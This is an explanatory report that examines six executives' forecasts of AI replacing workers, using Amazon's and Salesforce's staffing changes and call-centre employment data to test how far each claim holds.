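# Executives' forecasts of AI replacing workers: Altman, Jassy, Farley, Benioff, Musk and Lee

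## What the six executives forecast, and how the claims differ

Between January 2019 and November 2025, six business leaders spoke publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) taking over human work. Kai-Fu Lee gave a figure for the world's jobs, Jim Farley for American office workers, and Marc Benioff for the work inside his own company. Andy Jassy told his office staff to expect their numbers to shrink. Sam Altman singled out customer support, and Elon Musk forecast that nobody would need a job.

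Press reports often group these statements, which makes different claims look like stronger and weaker versions of one forecast. Ma (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar*, presented Farley's remark as the latest in a series of warnings that included Jassy's, and TechRadar's *AI will leave a lot of white-collar people behind* grouped them in much the same way. Reports usually compare the statements with a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Benioff's figure could be correct even in a year when his company hired people, and a smaller office staff at Amazon would be little evidence about jobs worldwide.

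### The speakers

Lee ran Google's China operations from 2005 to 2009, then founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, according to ChinaFile's *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence in China*. Jassy is chief executive of Amazon, the retail and cloud-computing company. Benioff founded and runs Salesforce, which sells business software and, increasingly, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Farley runs the carmaker Ford, as of October 2026 (Stan 2026, *Ford's CEO says it is too late for Europe to fend off*). Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which is also developing a humanoid robot.

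All of the executives but Farley sell or finance the technology they were describing. This financial interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check. Goldman (2025), in *The new CEO flex*, pointed out that investors take a high figure for AI's share of the work as a promise of savings, and customers take it as a reason to buy.

### What there is to count

The *task share* is the fraction of work tasks that AI does. Benioff's claim is of this kind, and it is less precise than a percentage suggests. Malvika Jethmalani, who founded the advisory firm Atvis Group, told Goldman that there is no common way to measure a "percent of work", because a company might count lines of code, completed tasks, saved hours or business results. Spokespeople for Salesforce, Google and Microsoft declined to explain their companies' figures. The choice of unit can change the figure a lot. Google's chief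 executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated over 30% of the company's code, but he estimated that engineers' productivity had risen by about 10%, measured in hours saved.

*Headcount* is the number of people who work in a firm, department or occupation. *Gross cuts* count only the jobs an employer removes, while *net change* also counts new hires and people who leave without being replaced. In the memo Amazon published, Jassy expected fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He said it was hard to know where this would net out, but still forecast a smaller total.

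*Attrition* is a fall in headcount from not replacing people who leave. It is easy to miss because nobody announces it. Axios described employers first ceasing to open new positions, then leaving vacant ones unfilled, and finally replacing existing workers with AI. Layoff counts would show only the last stage.

*Displacement* means that people lose a job, or never get one, because AI does the work. Those who never get one are hard to find in statistics because they don't appear in any firm's records. Displacement also differs from unemployment, since a clerk who loses a job to AI and then becomes an electrician still counts as displaced but is no longer unemployed.

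A job is *technically automatable* when a machine could do it, whether or not any employer has made the switch. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman says that ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that people still go to doctors and he would not want to do without one. If he is right about the diagnoses, that part of medicine is already technically automatable, even though doctors have not been displaced.

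### The six claims

Judging a forecast requires knowing its *deadline*, which is the date of the statement plus the period the speaker named. All six statements can be dated. Lee's interview aired on 13 January 2019, according to AI Superpowers' *Video Library*, a page on his book's website. Amazon's copy of the Jassy memo has no date, but Fortune (2025) reported it on the day he sent it, 17 June 2025. Benioff's remark appeared on 26 June in Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce CEO Says 30% of Internal Work Is Handled by AI* (2025), and Farley spoke the next day at the Aspen Ideas Festival, according to Fortune (2025). The Federal Reserve's transcript dates Altman's statement to 22 July, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* dates Musk's to 19 November.

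| Speaker | Date and occasion | Quantity | Out of what total | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 13 January 2019, CBS *60 Minutes* | Jobs that machines could do: about 40% | All jobs in the world | About January 2034 |
| Jassy | 17 June 2025, memo to employees | Net fall in headcount, of unstated size | Amazon's corporate workforce | "The next few years" |
| Benioff | 26 June 2025, Bloomberg interview | Task share: 30% to 50% | Work at Salesforce, perhaps only in some functions | None: he described the present |
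| Farley | 27 June 2025, Aspen Ideas Festival | Workers whom AI will replace: half | White-collar workers in the US | None |
| Altman | 22 July 2025, Federal Reserve conference | Human work in one occupation: gone | Customer support, with no country named | None |
| Musk | 19 November 2025, US-Saudi Investment Forum | The need to work: gone | Everyone | About November 2035 to November 2045 |

Lee's 40%, Benioff's 30% to 50% and Farley's half measure different things. Lee's figure is the share of the world's jobs that he expects machines to be able to do. Benioff's is a share of tasks at a single company, and reports differ on which tasks it covers. Quartz's *Marc Benioff says AI might even replace him one day* applied it to all of the company's work, whereas PYMNTS's *Salesforce Says AI Is Doing 30% of Its Coding and Customer Service* tied it to engineering, coding, support and service. Of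 the three, only Farley's is a forecast that AI will actually replace people. He did not define *white-collar work*, which usually means office, professional and administrative work, so the number of people in his "half" depends on the definition used.

Journalists sometimes changed the quantity an executive had forecast. In CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, the interviewer repeated Lee's 40% back to him as jobs that technology would displace. Lee corrected the word to "displaceable", though he had said "displace" himself a moment earlier. Three days before the broadcast, *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019) had already described the jobs in Lee's forecast as ones that robots *will* replace. Farley spoke of AI replacing half of white-collar workers, which is a gross figure. Ma summarized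 this as AI halving the number of white-collar jobs, which is a net figure and a stronger claim, because it leaves no room for new white-collar jobs to offset part of the loss.

Only Lee and Musk named a period in years. Lee said 15 years, which gives January 2034, but he allowed 15 to 20 years for people who drive for a living. A little later he spoke of "15 or 25 years" for the whole 40%, which could move the deadline to 2044. Musk was guessing at what "long term" might mean when he said "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that". The headline of Rogelberg (2025), *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, leaves out the hedge. Fortune republished that story in January 2026, but Musk's period still starts on the day he spoke. As of December 2026, Lee's deadline is about seven years off, and Musk's is about nine years off at the earliest.

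The other four executives were less specific about timing. Jassy gave no number, but if "a few" means three to five years, his forecast falls due between 2028 and 2030. TechSpot noted that Farley "did not elaborate", yet it placed the losses "in the coming years", a phrase that isn't in the remark Ma quoted. Altman named no period for customer support, although in the same conversation he expected a wave of robotics within three to seven years. He does seem to have had some timetable in mind for other jobs, since Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that in May 2026 he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had. Benioff's statement was about the situation in June 2025, so checking it requires a definition of "work" but no deadline. His only prediction was that he thought the trend would continue,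 and he gave no figure.

A forecast with a deadline can still be hard to test. Jassy predicted that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce but didn't say by how much, so he would be right whether it eliminated a hundred jobs or a hundred thousand. Musk could be right even if employment stayed the same, as long as people worked because they liked it; he compared having a job to growing one's own vegetables. Mass unemployment among people who need their wages would support Farley's forecast but count against Musk's.

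### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

Readers' most common mistake is to treat a share of tasks as a rate of job loss. Benioff did not do this. Kahn (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass* that, a month after giving his figure, Benioff argued that agents make people much more productive but are too unreliable to automate whole jobs. The arithmetic partly supports his argument.

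If a hypothetical firm of 100 people hands 40% of its tasks to AI, and every task takes the same time, its workers do the remaining 60% of the work behind each unit of output.

- If output is unchanged, the firm needs 60 people.
- If output grows by half, it needs 60 × 1.5 = 90.
- If output grows by two thirds, it needs 60 × 5/3 = 100, and headcount has not moved.

More generally, a firm that starts with N people, hands over a share s of its tasks and increases its output by a fraction g needs N × (1 − s) × (1 + g) people. Headcount stays the same when g equals s/(1 − s). Output would have to grow by about 43% at the bottom of Benioff's range (30%) and double at the top (50%). A high task share therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer workers, but avoiding cuts requires a lot of growth, and the growth required rises faster than the share.

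All of this assumes that the firm can pool the freed time across people. Suppose each of the 100 employees hands over two days of a five-day week to AI. Everybody then has two spare days, but no job has disappeared. To get down to 60 people at unchanged output, the firm must move the remaining three days' work of 40 employees (120 days in all) into the spare time of the other 60 (also 120 days). That may be easy among call-centre agents who all do the same work, but it is much harder when the 40 include the only payroll clerk and the only lawyer. A firm that can't pool any of the time keeps all 100 people, even at a task share of 40%.

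New work also reduces the saving. If checking the AI's output takes up a tenth of the firm's original working hours, the firm needs 70 people instead of the 60 from the simple calculation. The share used in the formula also has to be a share of working time. Google's 30% is a share of code, and using it would suggest that 70 engineers could do the work of 100, while Pichai's estimate of a 10% gain in productivity implies about 91.

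A firm can arrive at the same change in headcount in different ways. The firm in the middle case, which goes from 100 people to 90, might dismiss ten people. It might dismiss nobody and not replace ten people who leave, which is attrition. Or it might cut 30 jobs and hire 20 people with different skills. The net change is minus ten in each case, but the gross cuts are ten, zero and 30.

A result for one firm also does not carry over to a country. If the firm keeps all 100 people by taking customers from a competitor, the competitor may shrink instead. Employment across a whole occupation stays level only if total demand for its output grows.

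Altman's examples fall at the two ends of the range. He told the Federal Reserve's audience that programmers had become ten times more productive, and that the world might want a hundred or even a thousand times more software. A tenfold gain in productivity is equivalent to a task share of 90%, which at constant output would leave ten programmers out of every 100. If demand rose a hundredfold, the work would require 1,000. For customer support, he described an AI that can do everything a human agent at the company could do. The task share is then 100%, so extra calls create no work for people.

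## Forecasts about the speaker's own company: Amazon and Salesforce

Jassy and Benioff were both talking about companies they run. Their claims should be easier to check than a forecast about the world's jobs, because a company keeps count of its employees. Each man also has a large say in whether his forecast comes true, which is unusual for a forecaster.

### Jassy's argument

Much of the memo that Amazon published in June 2025 is about products. Jassy described the Alexa+ assistant, a shopping agent, tools for independent sellers and the AI services that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells to developers. He wrote that Amazon had over 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, and that this was a small fraction of what it would eventually build. He then forecast a smaller corporate workforce, which excludes the warehouse workers who make up most of Amazon's staff.

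Jassy left part of his reasoning unstated. Filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI agents take over routine work, such as searching for information, writing code and spotting anomalies in data.
2. Each employee gets more done, so Amazon needs fewer people for the same amount of work.
3. Growth and new kinds of job create some demand for staff, but less than the efficiency gains remove.
4. The corporate total falls.

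Jassy gave many examples of what agents can do, but no figures or argument about growth, which his conclusion depends on. Parts of the memo even support the opposite conclusion. He expected agents to let Amazon invent things faster, and a company with more projects may want more people to run them.

Amazon's sales growth gives a rough estimate of how much work AI would have to take over before the company needed fewer office workers. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 12% higher than a year before. If office work grew at the same rate, AI would have to take over about 11% of working time within a year just to keep headcount level (1 − 1/1.12), and about 29% after three such years. The real figures are probably lower, because office work need not grow as fast as sales and some revenue growth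 comes from higher prices.

Fortune (2025) reported on 1 July that Jassy had repeated the forecast and said that agents already handled coding, analytics and research at Amazon. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to ’embrace’ AI*, heard a different tone on the earnings call of 31 July, when Jassy promised that AI would make employees' jobs more enjoyable. This was a change of emphasis at most, since Jassy had already written in the memo that agents would make work "more exciting and fun".

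### The cuts and Amazon's explanations

Four months after the memo, Amazon announced that it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that the aim was to remove layers of management, reduce bureaucracy and move resources to the company's biggest bets. To explain why a company with strong results would cut jobs, she wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. That reasoning doesn't require AI to do the work of anyone who left.

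Journalists disagreed about how much of Amazon's layoffs to attribute to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) described the cuts as driven in part by the company's adoption of AI. Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) instead connected them with Amazon's spending on AI. On that account, AI spending could lead to layoffs even if AI never did any of the employees' work.

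On an earnings call two days after the announcement, Jassy said the cuts were not really about money and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He gave the reason as "culture". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took this to mean that the employees were a poor cultural fit. Jassy's next sentences, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted, suggest instead that he meant a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with more people and more layers than before. Gizmodo also reported his argument as one about size and complexity.

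In January 2026 Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 further cuts. Galetti repeated the October reasons almost word for word and attributed the new round to teams that hadn't finished reorganizing in the autumn. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026) reported that she also wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", though teams would keep reviewing their structure. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026), the January round affected retail, devices and the group working on artificial general intelligence, where it seems unlikely that AI had replaced the workers.

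The rounds since then have been much smaller:

- In early October 2026 Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, mainly in its stores division, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, listed customer service, support for sellers and retail engineering among the teams that lost people.
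- Later that month about 250 jobs went in devices and services. Quasim (2026), in *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*, gave operational efficiency and a better match with product priorities as the reasons.
- On 1 December Amazon cut several hundred more, in human resources and in teams working on books, Kindle and sales to businesses.

The early October round of job cuts matches the memo most closely, since Jassy had singled out a rebuilt customer service chatbot and AI tools for sellers. The match suggests that AI may have played a part, but the round involved only a few hundred jobs, and cuts in the departments that use these tools don't establish that the chatbot replaced anybody.

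Some coverage of the December round overstated what Amazon had said about the cause. Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, wrote that the company was making a point of denying any link with AI. Yet the spokesperson in the article, Brad Glasser, talked only about team structure and priorities. He gave the same statement to the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 for *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) was more careful, reporting that Amazon "has not said" AI directly caused the cuts. Jassy's remark of October 2025 is still the clearest denial, and it applies only to the first 14,000 job cuts.

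### Gross cuts, net change and cause

When the cuts began, Amazon had some 1.56 million employees, about 350,000 of them corporate, according to Fortune (2025). The two large rounds add up to 30,000 jobs, or 8.6% of the corporate staff. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* rounded this to 9%, and DW called it almost 10%. The three later rounds bring the total to roughly 31,000, about 9% of the corporate staff and 2% of the entire workforce.

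This is a gross figure, so it doesn't show how many corporate employees Amazon has now. Galetti did call the October 2025 round an "overall reduction" and mentioned hiring in some areas in the same sentence, which suggests that she had allowed for it, but she was announcing a plan. Three months later Amazon was still recruiting for other roles, as TheWrap's *Amazon to Cut Another 16,000 Jobs* noted. Most employees in the affected teams also had 90 days to look for another position inside the company, and anyone who found one stayed in the headcount. If Amazon has hired 10,000 people from outside into corporate positions it would otherwise have left empty, the fall is nearer 21,000. Attrition, however, could make the fall larger than the announced cuts. Calculating the actual fall would require a corporate headcount for late 2026, on the same definition as the 350,000.

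A net fall is still likely. Cuts of 9% in little more than a year are hard to offset without meaning to, and Amazon's managers said they wanted a leaner organization. A fall would match the direction Jassy forecast and would come well before his deadline, on any reasonable reading of it.

A smaller workforce still wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Amazon's workforce doubled during the pandemic, and in 2023, two years before Jassy's memo, the company cut 27,000 jobs, about as many as in the two recent rounds together. It made those cuts without AI agents and could presumably do so again for similar reasons. To credit AI, one would want evidence that the teams using it most heavily shrank more than comparable teams and kept up their output afterwards. Amazon's announcements contain no such comparison.

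### Has Amazon engaged in AI washing?

*AI washing* means attributing job cuts to AI when they have other causes. It appeals to companies because becoming more efficient sounds better to investors than having hired too many people.

Amazon arguably encouraged people to attribute its job cuts to AI. Jassy said publicly in June 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, so many readers already had AI in mind as the explanation when the company made large cuts in October. Galetti reinforced that impression by putting AI at the centre of her answer about why the company was cutting jobs while it was doing well. Looking ahead to 2026, she referred to Jassy's earlier comments and promised further "efficiency gains", a phrase he had used in his June memo for the benefits of AI.

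The opposing case seems stronger. If Amazon had wanted to credit AI for the cuts, Jassy probably wouldn't have told investors two days later that AI wasn't the reason. Amazon sells AI services, and saying that its own AI had let it cut 14,000 jobs would have been a powerful advertisement for them, but Jassy didn't say it. In January Galetti again cited layers and bureaucracy. So far the label fits some of the headlines better than it fits Amazon's own account.

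Amazon could later cite the 14,000 job cuts of October 2025 as proof that Jassy's forecast came true, but that would contradict his statement that AI had little to do with them.

Executives may also understate AI's role when they cut jobs, because the remaining employees will wonder whether they are next, and Amazon needs those employees to adopt the same tools. Jassy's "not right now, at least" leaves room for AI to matter later, and a manager who removes a layer of management may be relying on AI to cover the work without saying so in the announcement. An outsider can't tell how often this happened.

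### What Benioff claimed about Salesforce

Since Salesforce declined to explain Benioff's task share of 30% to 50%, outsiders can only compare it with what he has said about staffing.

Benioff later gave figures for customer support. He said that by September 2025 the support staff had fallen from 9,000 people to about 5,000. He also said that AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, with satisfaction scores similar to those for human staff.

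The number of support staff fell by 4,000, or 44%. If the amount of support work had stayed the same and everyone had worked at the same pace, AI would now be doing 44% of the work, which is within Benioff's range. If demand for support had grown by 10%, AI's share would be just under 50%. His claim is consistent with his staffing numbers for this one department, though both come from him.

Benioff's claim is harder to accept for the company as a whole. Salesforce had about 76,000 employees at the start of 2025, and roughly 12% of them worked in support. Even if AI did half of all support work, that would be only about 6% of the work at Salesforce. To reach 30% overall, AI would also have to do more than a quarter of everything else, including sales, finance and legal work. The claim is much more plausible if he meant only engineering, coding, support and service.

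The 1.5 million conversations provide little independent support unless we know how long each would have taken a person. Spread over 4,000 jobs, they come to 375 per job. Somebody who answers 40 simple questions a day would get through 375 in about two weeks, while an engineer who handles two difficult cases a day would need around nine months. The satisfaction scores are better evidence because they bear on whether the AI did the job acceptably. But if the AI takes the easy questions and passes the hard ones to people, equal scores don't mean equal ability.

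### Where the 4,000 went

Salesforce said it had stopped filling some support vacancies, because AI had reduced the need for them, and had moved other employees into different parts of the business. By this account, the figure of 4,000, which press coverage often reported as layoffs, is the net fall in support staff, and much of it came from attrition and redeployment.

The distinction affects the company total because each person who moved to another department reduced the support headcount but did not change the total. The 4,000 are 44% of support and about 5% of Salesforce's 76,000 employees. If 1,000 of them moved, for example, Salesforce lost 3,000 people, or 4%, before counting new hires.

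It also affects how to read Benioff's more reassuring statements. When Kahn interviewed him in July 2025, he rejected the idea that AI would displace white-collar workers on a mass scale. Some weeks later he described a support department that had shrunk by almost half. He could fairly reply that one department doesn't represent the whole economy, and that leaving a vacancy unfilled is different from dismissing someone. But people who would have taken those support jobs, and now can't, count as displaced in the sense used here, even if the department shrinks without any current employee losing a job.

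In May 2026 Benioff said that the number of engineers at Salesforce was flat and that the sales staff was growing. Together with the fall in support staff, this resembles Jassy's description of Amazon, with fewer people in some jobs and more in others. Unlike Jassy, Benioff did not forecast a smaller total workforce. If Salesforce has added 4,000 salespeople since early 2025, that increase offsets the whole fall in support staff.

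The flat engineering staff casts some doubt on the 30% to 50% claim. If AI took over that share of engineers' working time and their number didn't change, their output must have grown by between 43% and 100%. That is possible, since a software company can always find more to build. The more mundane explanation is that AI produces a large share of the code while engineers spend their time specifying, checking and fixing it, in which case the share of working time it has taken over is well below the claimed 30% to 50%.

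### When the speaker can make the forecast come true

Jassy's forecast is partly a plan, because he has great influence over how many office workers Amazon employs. A smaller corporate staff in 2028 would therefore be stronger evidence that he did what he said than that he understood what AI could do. If 8% of the 350,000 office workers left in an ordinary year and Amazon replaced none of them, headcount would drop by 28,000, nearly as much as in the two large rounds of layoffs. The forecast of a smaller workforce would then come true even if every AI project at the company failed.

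The memo could help make its forecast come true. A manager who has read that the chief executive expects fewer employees will hesitate to ask for more, and may be refused. Fortune (2025) asked on the day of the memo whether Jassy had published it because parts of Amazon were resisting AI and needed a public push.

Benioff has similar power over the share of tasks that AI does at Salesforce. The company can send every customer to an AI agent first, which raises the number of AI conversations whether or not customers are better off. It can also decide which work to count when calculating the share.

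The two men's statements are still useful, because they know their companies' plans and have reason to be careful: a firm that cuts support too far will get complaints from its customers. The person who approves the budget is about as good a source as there is on whether a company will employ fewer people in these jobs, but he is much less reliable on whether AI can do the work, particularly when he sells the AI. Salesforce's support department also serves as a demonstration of the agents the company sells to others. Benioff's two messages, that AI can do up to half of the work and that buyers needn't expect mass layoffs, suit that business well.

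The parts of a forecast that the speaker doesn't control deserve more weight. For Jassy, that means whether Amazon's remaining office staff maintain the company's output without Amazon bringing back their former colleagues as contractors or new hires a year later. For Benioff, it means whether customers with difficult problems still get them solved, as measured by someone outside Salesforce.

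## The forecast that an occupation will disappear: Altman on customer support

Unlike Jassy and Benioff, Altman was forecasting how many support agents other companies would employ, which he doesn't control. He made the forecast on 22 July 2025, when Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked him where AI would destroy and create jobs. Altman first said that the world is badly short of labour, and gave the hour people spend in a doctor's waiting room as a sign. Then he said that some areas were "totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as his example.

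Altman described an AI that answers at once, makes no mistakes and never transfers the caller. The Guardian's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear* (2025) interpreted his use of the present tense to mean that the change was already complete. In the Federal Reserve transcript, he concludes that callers are "going to be talking to an AI, and that's fine". The Guardian garbled this line, describing the caller as "on target and AI".

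Altman could have meant that an AI would take every call first while companies kept some people for the cases it couldn't settle. His remark about transfers suggests that he meant there would be no human agents at all, which is the claim examined here. Earlier in the conversation he had said that "no one knows what happens next" in the economy.

On 10 September 2025 (The Singju Post, 2025), Altman returned to the subject on Tucker Carlson's show. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*, Roche (2025) reports that he was "confident" that many people who do customer support by phone or computer would lose their jobs to an AI that does the work better. NDTV reported that he felt "way less certain" about programmers.

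The September version is weaker in one respect, because it covers "a lot" of customer support rather than all of it. But it also requires people to lose their jobs, and the occupation could disappear without that. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* cites a McKinsey figure that roughly half of customer service agents leave within a year. A company that stopped replacing them could lose most of its agents in two or three years without dismissing anyone.

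### The separate claim about 30% to 40% of tasks

Later that September, in Berlin, an interviewer for the Axel Springer Global Reporters Network asked Altman what percentage of today's jobs would disappear. He replied that he found it more useful to think about tasks. He could easily imagine AI doing "30, 40 percent of the tasks" in the economy in the not very distant future (*When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive*, 2025).

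NDTV's *GPT-5 Smarter Than Me* reported this as a warning that AI could replace 40% of jobs by 2030. Altman did not mention 40% of jobs or 2030 in that answer. He had mentioned 2030 in reply to an earlier question about when AI would surpass human intelligence.

The task claim and the customer support claim are also nearly independent. *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a blog post by the vendor Simple AI, cites CMP Research's count of about 2.6 million frontline customer-contact workers in the US in 2025. The projections in Contact Center Pipeline (2025) imply about 170 million US jobs in 2024, so these workers hold about 1.5% of them. If AI did all of their work and nothing else, it would do around 1.5% of the economy's tasks. AI could also do 40% of the tasks in every job, including support, without any occupation disappearing.

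### What the forecast assumes

Altman described a good phone call and drew a conclusion about an occupation. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. AI can do everything that a support agent does.
2. Companies adopt it wherever they now employ agents.
3. Customers accept it.
4. Cheaper support doesn't create enough new work for human agents to replace what they lose.

Employment could fall a long way if these premises are only mostly true. For the occupation to disappear, they have to hold almost everywhere.

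### Can AI do the whole job?

Chatbots at the payments company Klarna handled two thirds of customer service conversations, but by July 2025 the company had started hiring people again, according to Thubron's *Sam Altman warns AI could wipe out entire job categories*. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the chatbots were cheaper but offered "lower quality".

An AI that handles two thirds of conversations may also be doing much less than two thirds of the work. If the remaining third are harder and take three times as long each, people still do 60% of the work, measured by time.

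Klarna's experience is evidence against Altman's statement that AI could already do everything a support agent could. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do in late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since then.

*AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a study published in 2025, which found that AI assistance raised the number of issues support workers resolved per hour by 15%. That is equivalent to a task share of about 13% (1 − 1/1.15). Less experienced workers gained the most. But the researchers measured AI that helps a person, so their result is not an upper limit on what an AI can do alone.

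People in the industry were sceptical of Altman's forecast. Jake Tyler of Glia, which sells support automation, said "totally gone" might come true for some businesses but not for most, because many processes still need a person. Roche quotes similar doubts from three other companies that sell such tools. Sellers of automation normally have a reason to exaggerate what it can do, which makes their doubts more credible. However, their customers include call-centre managers who may not want to hear that their departments will be eliminated.

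Altman's first premise was probably false when he stated it. It could still become true for most support work. The hardest cases may be the rare ones in which an agent has to work around a company's own systems.

### Will companies adopt it?

Companies have a strong financial motive to replace call-centre workers with AI. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a human agent costs $2–10 per call, compared with pennies for an AI. Some American companies, such as AT&T and Wells Fargo, employ more than 30,000 call-centre workers. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Even a 50% cut would leave half the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that the occupation will disappear.

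AI adoption has changed staffing less than the cost difference might suggest. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported a World Bank finding that two thirds of Philippine firms exporting digital services were implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of jobs change. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that by 2027 half of companies would abandon plans to cut their support staff. In a survey described by Outsource Accelerator, half of customer service leaders had paused hiring or planned to within 18 months, so many companies may be shrinking their support staff by attrition.

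Salesforce's support department shrank by almost half, which suggests that a large company can make this change quickly once it decides to. Slow adoption at other companies is mostly a reason to expect the occupation to disappear later. It would be evidence against the forecast itself only if some companies had a lasting reason to keep people in these jobs.

### Will customers accept it?

Altman argued from his own preferences. He doesn't mind an AI on a support line, though he wants a human doctor. Other customers may feel differently. The LessWrong essay reports a strong preference for dealing with people, and Siemiatkowski wanted Klarna's customers to have the option of talking to a person.

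However, the company usually decides whether a person or an AI answers, and a dissatisfied caller can only complain or switch to a competitor. Callers' preferences should therefore matter most where switching is easy or a wrong answer is expensive.

Customer support could survive as an occupation even if only a small minority of callers insisted on a person. If one caller in ten did, and those calls took as long as any other, about a tenth of the agents would keep their jobs, and the occupation would not be "totally" gone.

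### Will cheaper support create more human work?

The LessWrong essay argues that there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer". People call their bank because something has gone wrong, and a fall in the bank's costs won't make them call more often.

Some economists expect AI to increase demand for call-centre workers in countries such as the Philippines. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI lowers language barriers. Fortune compared this with an early translation tool on eBay, which raised international exports by 17.5%. But Harrington's argument supports growth in the Philippines better than growth worldwide, because moving a job there from the United States doesn't change the total number of agents.

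New demand for support also won't necessarily lead to hiring. Altman told the Federal Reserve's audience about an Uber driver who ran a small business with ChatGPT, which answered his customers' emails. The driver couldn't have afforded support staff, so nobody lost a job, but the extra work didn't create one either.

The argument that growing demand will preserve support jobs is strong as long as AI only assists workers, since 15% more support work would offset a 15% gain in productivity. The argument weakens quickly as AI does a larger share of the tasks.

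### The employment record

Worldwide, the number of call-centre workers is falling slowly. Headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

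The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't prove much. Revelio's comparison with other office work is better evidence. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount kept pace with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, other white-collar employment has continued to grow while call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk. A general slump in office hiring can't explain that difference, although something else specific to call centres might.

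Jamaica's outsourcing sector is a reason not to attribute every decline in employment to AI. Employment there fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Yoni Epstein, who heads the industry's association, blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers.

Meanwhile, Philippine contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4% to 1.68 million, according to the industry's own figures. Ayeng (2026) reports in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, the trade body behind the total, presents AI as good for the sector.

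This growth is compatible with a global decline. The research firm Cavell, which Roche cites, put demand for contact-centre agents at 15.3 million in 2025. The Philippine gain is about 0.4% of that total, while a 5.3% fall would be about 800,000 jobs. These figures are rough because the three organizations define the industry differently.

The Philippine gain is a net figure, so AI may still have displaced people there, and The Straits Times notes that hiring might have been faster without AI. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) found that revenue from exported services was still rising while employment growth slowed. The wider outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. The Straits Times attributes the cut partly to the original target being too ambitious.

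In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### How fast could the occupation shrink?

A fall of 5.3% in about two and three-quarter years is roughly 2% a year. At that rate, call-centre employment would halve in about 35 years and take more than a century to fall by nine tenths. In the gloomiest forecasts mentioned by Value the Markets, half of call-centre jobs disappear within a decade, which would require a fall of about 6.7% a year.

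The number of agents could fall much faster than it has in the past. The past rate comes from years when AI did a small part of the work, and as AI's share rises, each further increase of the same size removes a larger fraction of the remaining jobs. If the volume of work is constant, raising AI's share from zero to 10% reduces the number of agents a company needs by 10%, while raising it from 80% to 90% reduces the number by half.

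Small annual declines can therefore become large ones suddenly. If the annual decline started at 2% and doubled every year, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, employment would halve in five years. Companies could easily make such cuts because turnover is high, and they now have to replace huge numbers of leavers to keep headcount roughly steady.

The decline seems likely to accelerate somewhat, since the latest quarterly drop was the steepest. Disappearance is a much stronger claim, and AI's share of cases could stay well below 100% for years if the remaining ones are difficult enough.

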